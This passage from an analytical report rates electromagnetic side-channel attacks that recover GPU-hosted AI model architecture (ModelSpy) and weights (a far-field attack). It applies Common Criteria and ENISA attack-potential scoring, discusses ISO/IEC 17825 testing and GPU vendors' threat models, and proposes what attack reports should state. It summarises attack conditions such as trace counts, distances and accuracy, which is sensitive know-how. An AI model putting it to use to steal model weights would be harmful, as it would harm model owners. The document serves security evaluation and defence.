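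| Factor | ModelSpy: identification | ModelSpy: exploitation | Far-field weights: identification | Far-field weights: exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 | 3 | 5 | Not practical |
| Expertise | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Design knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Devices needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Special samples | 0 | – | 9 | – |
| Total | 11 | 7 | 22 | Not practical |

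#### ModelSpy

ModelSpy's total is 18, which is in the Basic range. Developing the attack required experts and probably took more than a month. Repeating it should take less than a day for someone who has the trained software and can follow instructions. The attacker needs no confidential information about the GPU and can practise on a card bought from a shop.

The equipment score could easily be higher. ENISA uses price as its main guide and counts anything up to €10,000 as standard. ModelSpy's small software-defined radio and antenna cost less than that. But ENISA also lists workstations for recording electromagnetic signals as specialised equipment. Classing the receiver that way would add four points and move the total to 22, in the Enhanced-Basic range.

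The total could also fall, because evaluators stop awarding points for the work of inventing an attack once it is well established. If a proficient person could get ModelSpy working on a new target within a week, the identification score would drop from 11 to 5 and the total to 12. A product with a weakness scoring that low would get no rating.

These scores assume that the attack works on a stranger's computer, which nobody has demonstrated.

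#### Far-field weights

The far-field attack on weights gets the hardest rating because it has no practical exploitation phase. Horvath and colleagues relied on seven known weights, which are like a special sample that only the adapter's developer can supply. Nobody has found a way to do the attack without them.

Suppose someone found a way to recover the weights without that help, and repeating the attack took one to four months. The identification score would fall to 13 and the exploitation score would be 16, for a total of 29, which is in the Moderate range. If repeating the attack took more than four months, the total would be 31 and the rating would stay High. The rating therefore depends heavily on how much computing the new method would need.

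Even with a High rating, the leak could still do harm. Common Criteria evaluators use the term "residual vulnerability" for a known weakness that the assumed attacker can't exploit in the product's current surroundings, and they have to record it even when the product passes. The term describes far-field weight leakage well.

#### Where the smartcard scale fits badly

Smartcard evaluators count how many cards an attacker needs, since a thief can take a card home and study it for as long as necessary. But an eavesdropper outside an office may have only a few minutes. The general Common Criteria method accounts for access time in its "window of opportunity" factor. It rates access as "easy" if the attack needs less than a day, "moderate" if it needs less than a month, and "difficult" if it needs a month or more. The rating also depends on how many devices the attack needs.

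On that scale, ModelSpy's recording would be easy. Based on the earlier estimates, the far-field weight recordings would also be easy at one metre (11 hours) and moderate at six metres (17 days), provided that the target kept running the necessary prompts.

ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023) includes the window of opportunity as well as access to the device, so it may be a better starting point for grading attacks on a GPU in a building the attacker doesn't control.

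The points are also only conventions. The Common Criteria method describes its example values as "not mathematically proven" and notes that they may need adjusting for different technologies. The scores don't include the value of the targeted asset or the probability that anyone will try to steal it.

### What an ISO/IEC 17825 test can certify

A leakage test does not measure attack potential. The main international standard for such tests is ISO/IEC 17825, *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules* (2024), which replaced the 2016 edition that Whitnall and Oswald criticised.

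The standard covers cryptographic modules, such as the chip that stores a server's encryption keys. Testers use only the module's external inputs and outputs, and look for timing, power or electromagnetic leakage while it performs cryptographic operations. The aim is a repeatable "push-button" test at moderate cost.

A pass means the module met the standard's criteria with the equipment, data and effort that the testers used. ISO/IEC say this provides low to medium assurance, and that a closed-box test can't provide high assurance. Attackers may still succeed with more resources or more sophisticated methods. The test also doesn't cover leakage outside the tested operations, such as emissions produced as a key moves between parts of a chip.

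A laboratory can't use the standard to certify that a GPU protects a model's weights. Multiplying an input by a weight isn't a cryptographic operation, and the pass criteria weren't designed for it. A laboratory could still use the statistical methods, as Horvath and colleagues did with the t-test, but it would have to justify its own criteria. ISO/IEC also note that a device with a complicated software stack needs different criteria from one that runs a single simple program.

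The standard is more useful for the hardware that holds the keys to encrypted weights. If that hardware passes, it is some evidence that the keys are hard to extract, but the result doesn't cover the weights after the GPU has decrypted them.

A failed test doesn't establish how far away an attacker could be, because testers measure at the module's boundary.

### What GPU makers take responsibility for

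A threat model describes which attackers a product should withstand and which its owner must guard against. In a Common Criteria evaluation, the developer has to state the threats and the conditions in which customers will use the product. Evaluators can exclude attacks that those conditions prevent. For example, restricting physical access to authorised people may rule out tampering.

Companies that sell confidential computing hardware have generally excluded elaborate physical attacks from their threat models. That is reasonable for attacks that need a probe on the chip, which a locked room can prevent, but less reasonable for attacks that use an antenna, because the owner of an office computer may not control the room next door.

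GPU makers' public responses to research on emissions have not been specific enough to serve as a threat model. For example, Nvidia's and AMD's replies to Zhan and colleagues would not help a buyer decide how far away to keep strangers. But Nvidia later advised turning off power and temperature readings on shared GPUs, which suggests that it takes responsibility for some leaks that other customers' software could exploit.

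Xiao and colleagues ask GPU makers to consider attacks like theirs. A maker could do so without promising to stop them, by stating whether its threat model includes an antenna outside the case, which secrets it covers, and whether the owner is expected to provide shielding. Buyers could then compare products and know which protection they had to arrange themselves.

### Early warning or false alarm?

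Security specialists can agree on all the measurements and still disagree about how loudly to announce them.

The argument for an early warning is that attacks can improve faster than buildings can be changed. Better analysis cut the number of traces needed to recover one AES byte almost thirtyfold in seven months. An operator may keep its GPUs for several years and its building for decades, and adding shielding to a finished building is expensive. An attacker can also store today's recordings and analyse them later with better methods, though the stolen model will be worth less by then. ENISA expects its equipment scores to need regular revision because computing power grows and tools become cheaper.

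Critics of unqualified alarms point out that security budgets are limited. Money spent on a shielded room can't also pay for checking insiders or fixing a server that hackers could enter today, and insiders and hackers have a much longer record of success. Repeated warnings about attacks that never happen may also make operators less likely to listen to the next warning.

Attacks can become less effective as hardware changes, even though the best known method can't get worse. ModelSpy was much less accurate against a generation of GPUs it hadn't trained on. A future GPU could leak more or less than current ones, or could do so much work in parallel that individual weights become harder to separate.

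The two papers contain wording that could support either side. After describing the theft of model parameters, Horvath and colleagues write that "such attacks are possible in the far field and even through glass". Near the end of the paper, they say that exploiting the leakage is not yet practical. A reader who saw only the first statement could take it to mean that someone had stolen a model's parameters through a window.

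The ModelSpy abstract reports 97.6% accuracy and a working distance of up to 6 metres in the same sentence. Both figures are correct, but the team measured that accuracy at one metre, and accuracy was lower at greater distances.

The argument for early warning is strongest when a precaution is easy to take now and hard to add later. A company planning a new building can reasonably keep its most sensitive machines away from outside walls after seeing a level 2 or level 3 result. The same result doesn't justify masking, because masking could halve a model's speed and the company could add it later if the attack improved. Evidence for attacks that recover a model's architecture has reached level 4, so an owner with an unusual and valuable architecture has a reason to act sooner.

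### What a sound report should state

Much of this disagreement would disappear if papers and press releases gave the conditions next to the result. Seven items cover most of what a reader needs:

| Item | Far-field weight attack | ModelSpy |
|---|---|---|
| Traces before averaging | 2 million | One run |
| Success rate over all secrets tried | First in one of three cases shown; total tried not stated | 97.6% of recording time labelled correctly over 260 networks; number of perfect recoveries not stated |
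| Inputs known or chosen | Known, and each repeated 500 times | Neither |
| Transfer between devices | One card tested | Tested between card models, but not between two cards of the same model |
| Distance and obstacles | 1 m with glass; 25 cm without | Up to 7 m; walls tested separately |
| Other workloads running | None reported | Wi-Fi traffic nearby; no second job on the GPU reported |
| Change that would reverse the verdict | A way to recover weights without knowing their neighbours | Failure on a second card or on single images |

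Horvath and colleagues give the number of traces both before and after averaging, but someone summarising their work could truthfully mention only the 4,000 averaged traces.

The success rate should be calculated over every secret the researchers tried, ideally chosen at random before they saw any results. Recovering 59 randomly chosen weights without a failure would support a claim of at least 95% success, at the usual 95% confidence level. Three good examples are too few to support that claim, however clear each one is.

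Reports should also specify whether the attacker knows the inputs, chooses them or neither, because a bystander, a customer and someone who controls the software have very different access to them.

For other workloads, the most useful test would run a second job on the same GPU and a second GPU in the same machine, because both are common in real use.

With these details, the main results fit into a few sentences. The result for weights would read, "At one metre through glass, using 2 million recordings, the attack ranked the correct value first, fifth and twelfth for three weights of a public model. The attacker knew the inputs and seven neighbouring weights." The result for architecture would read, "At five metres, using one recording, the attack identified the type of layer for 86.7% of the running time. The attacker had trained it on the same card, which was processing large batches."

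Authors most often leave out the last item in the table, which lets readers keep the verdict up to date. Anyone who judges weight theft impractical today should change their mind if a team recovers a complete set of secret adapter weights from one metre away, using only ordinary prompts. Anyone who considers architecture theft practical should reconsider if ModelSpy fails on computers its developers have never touched.
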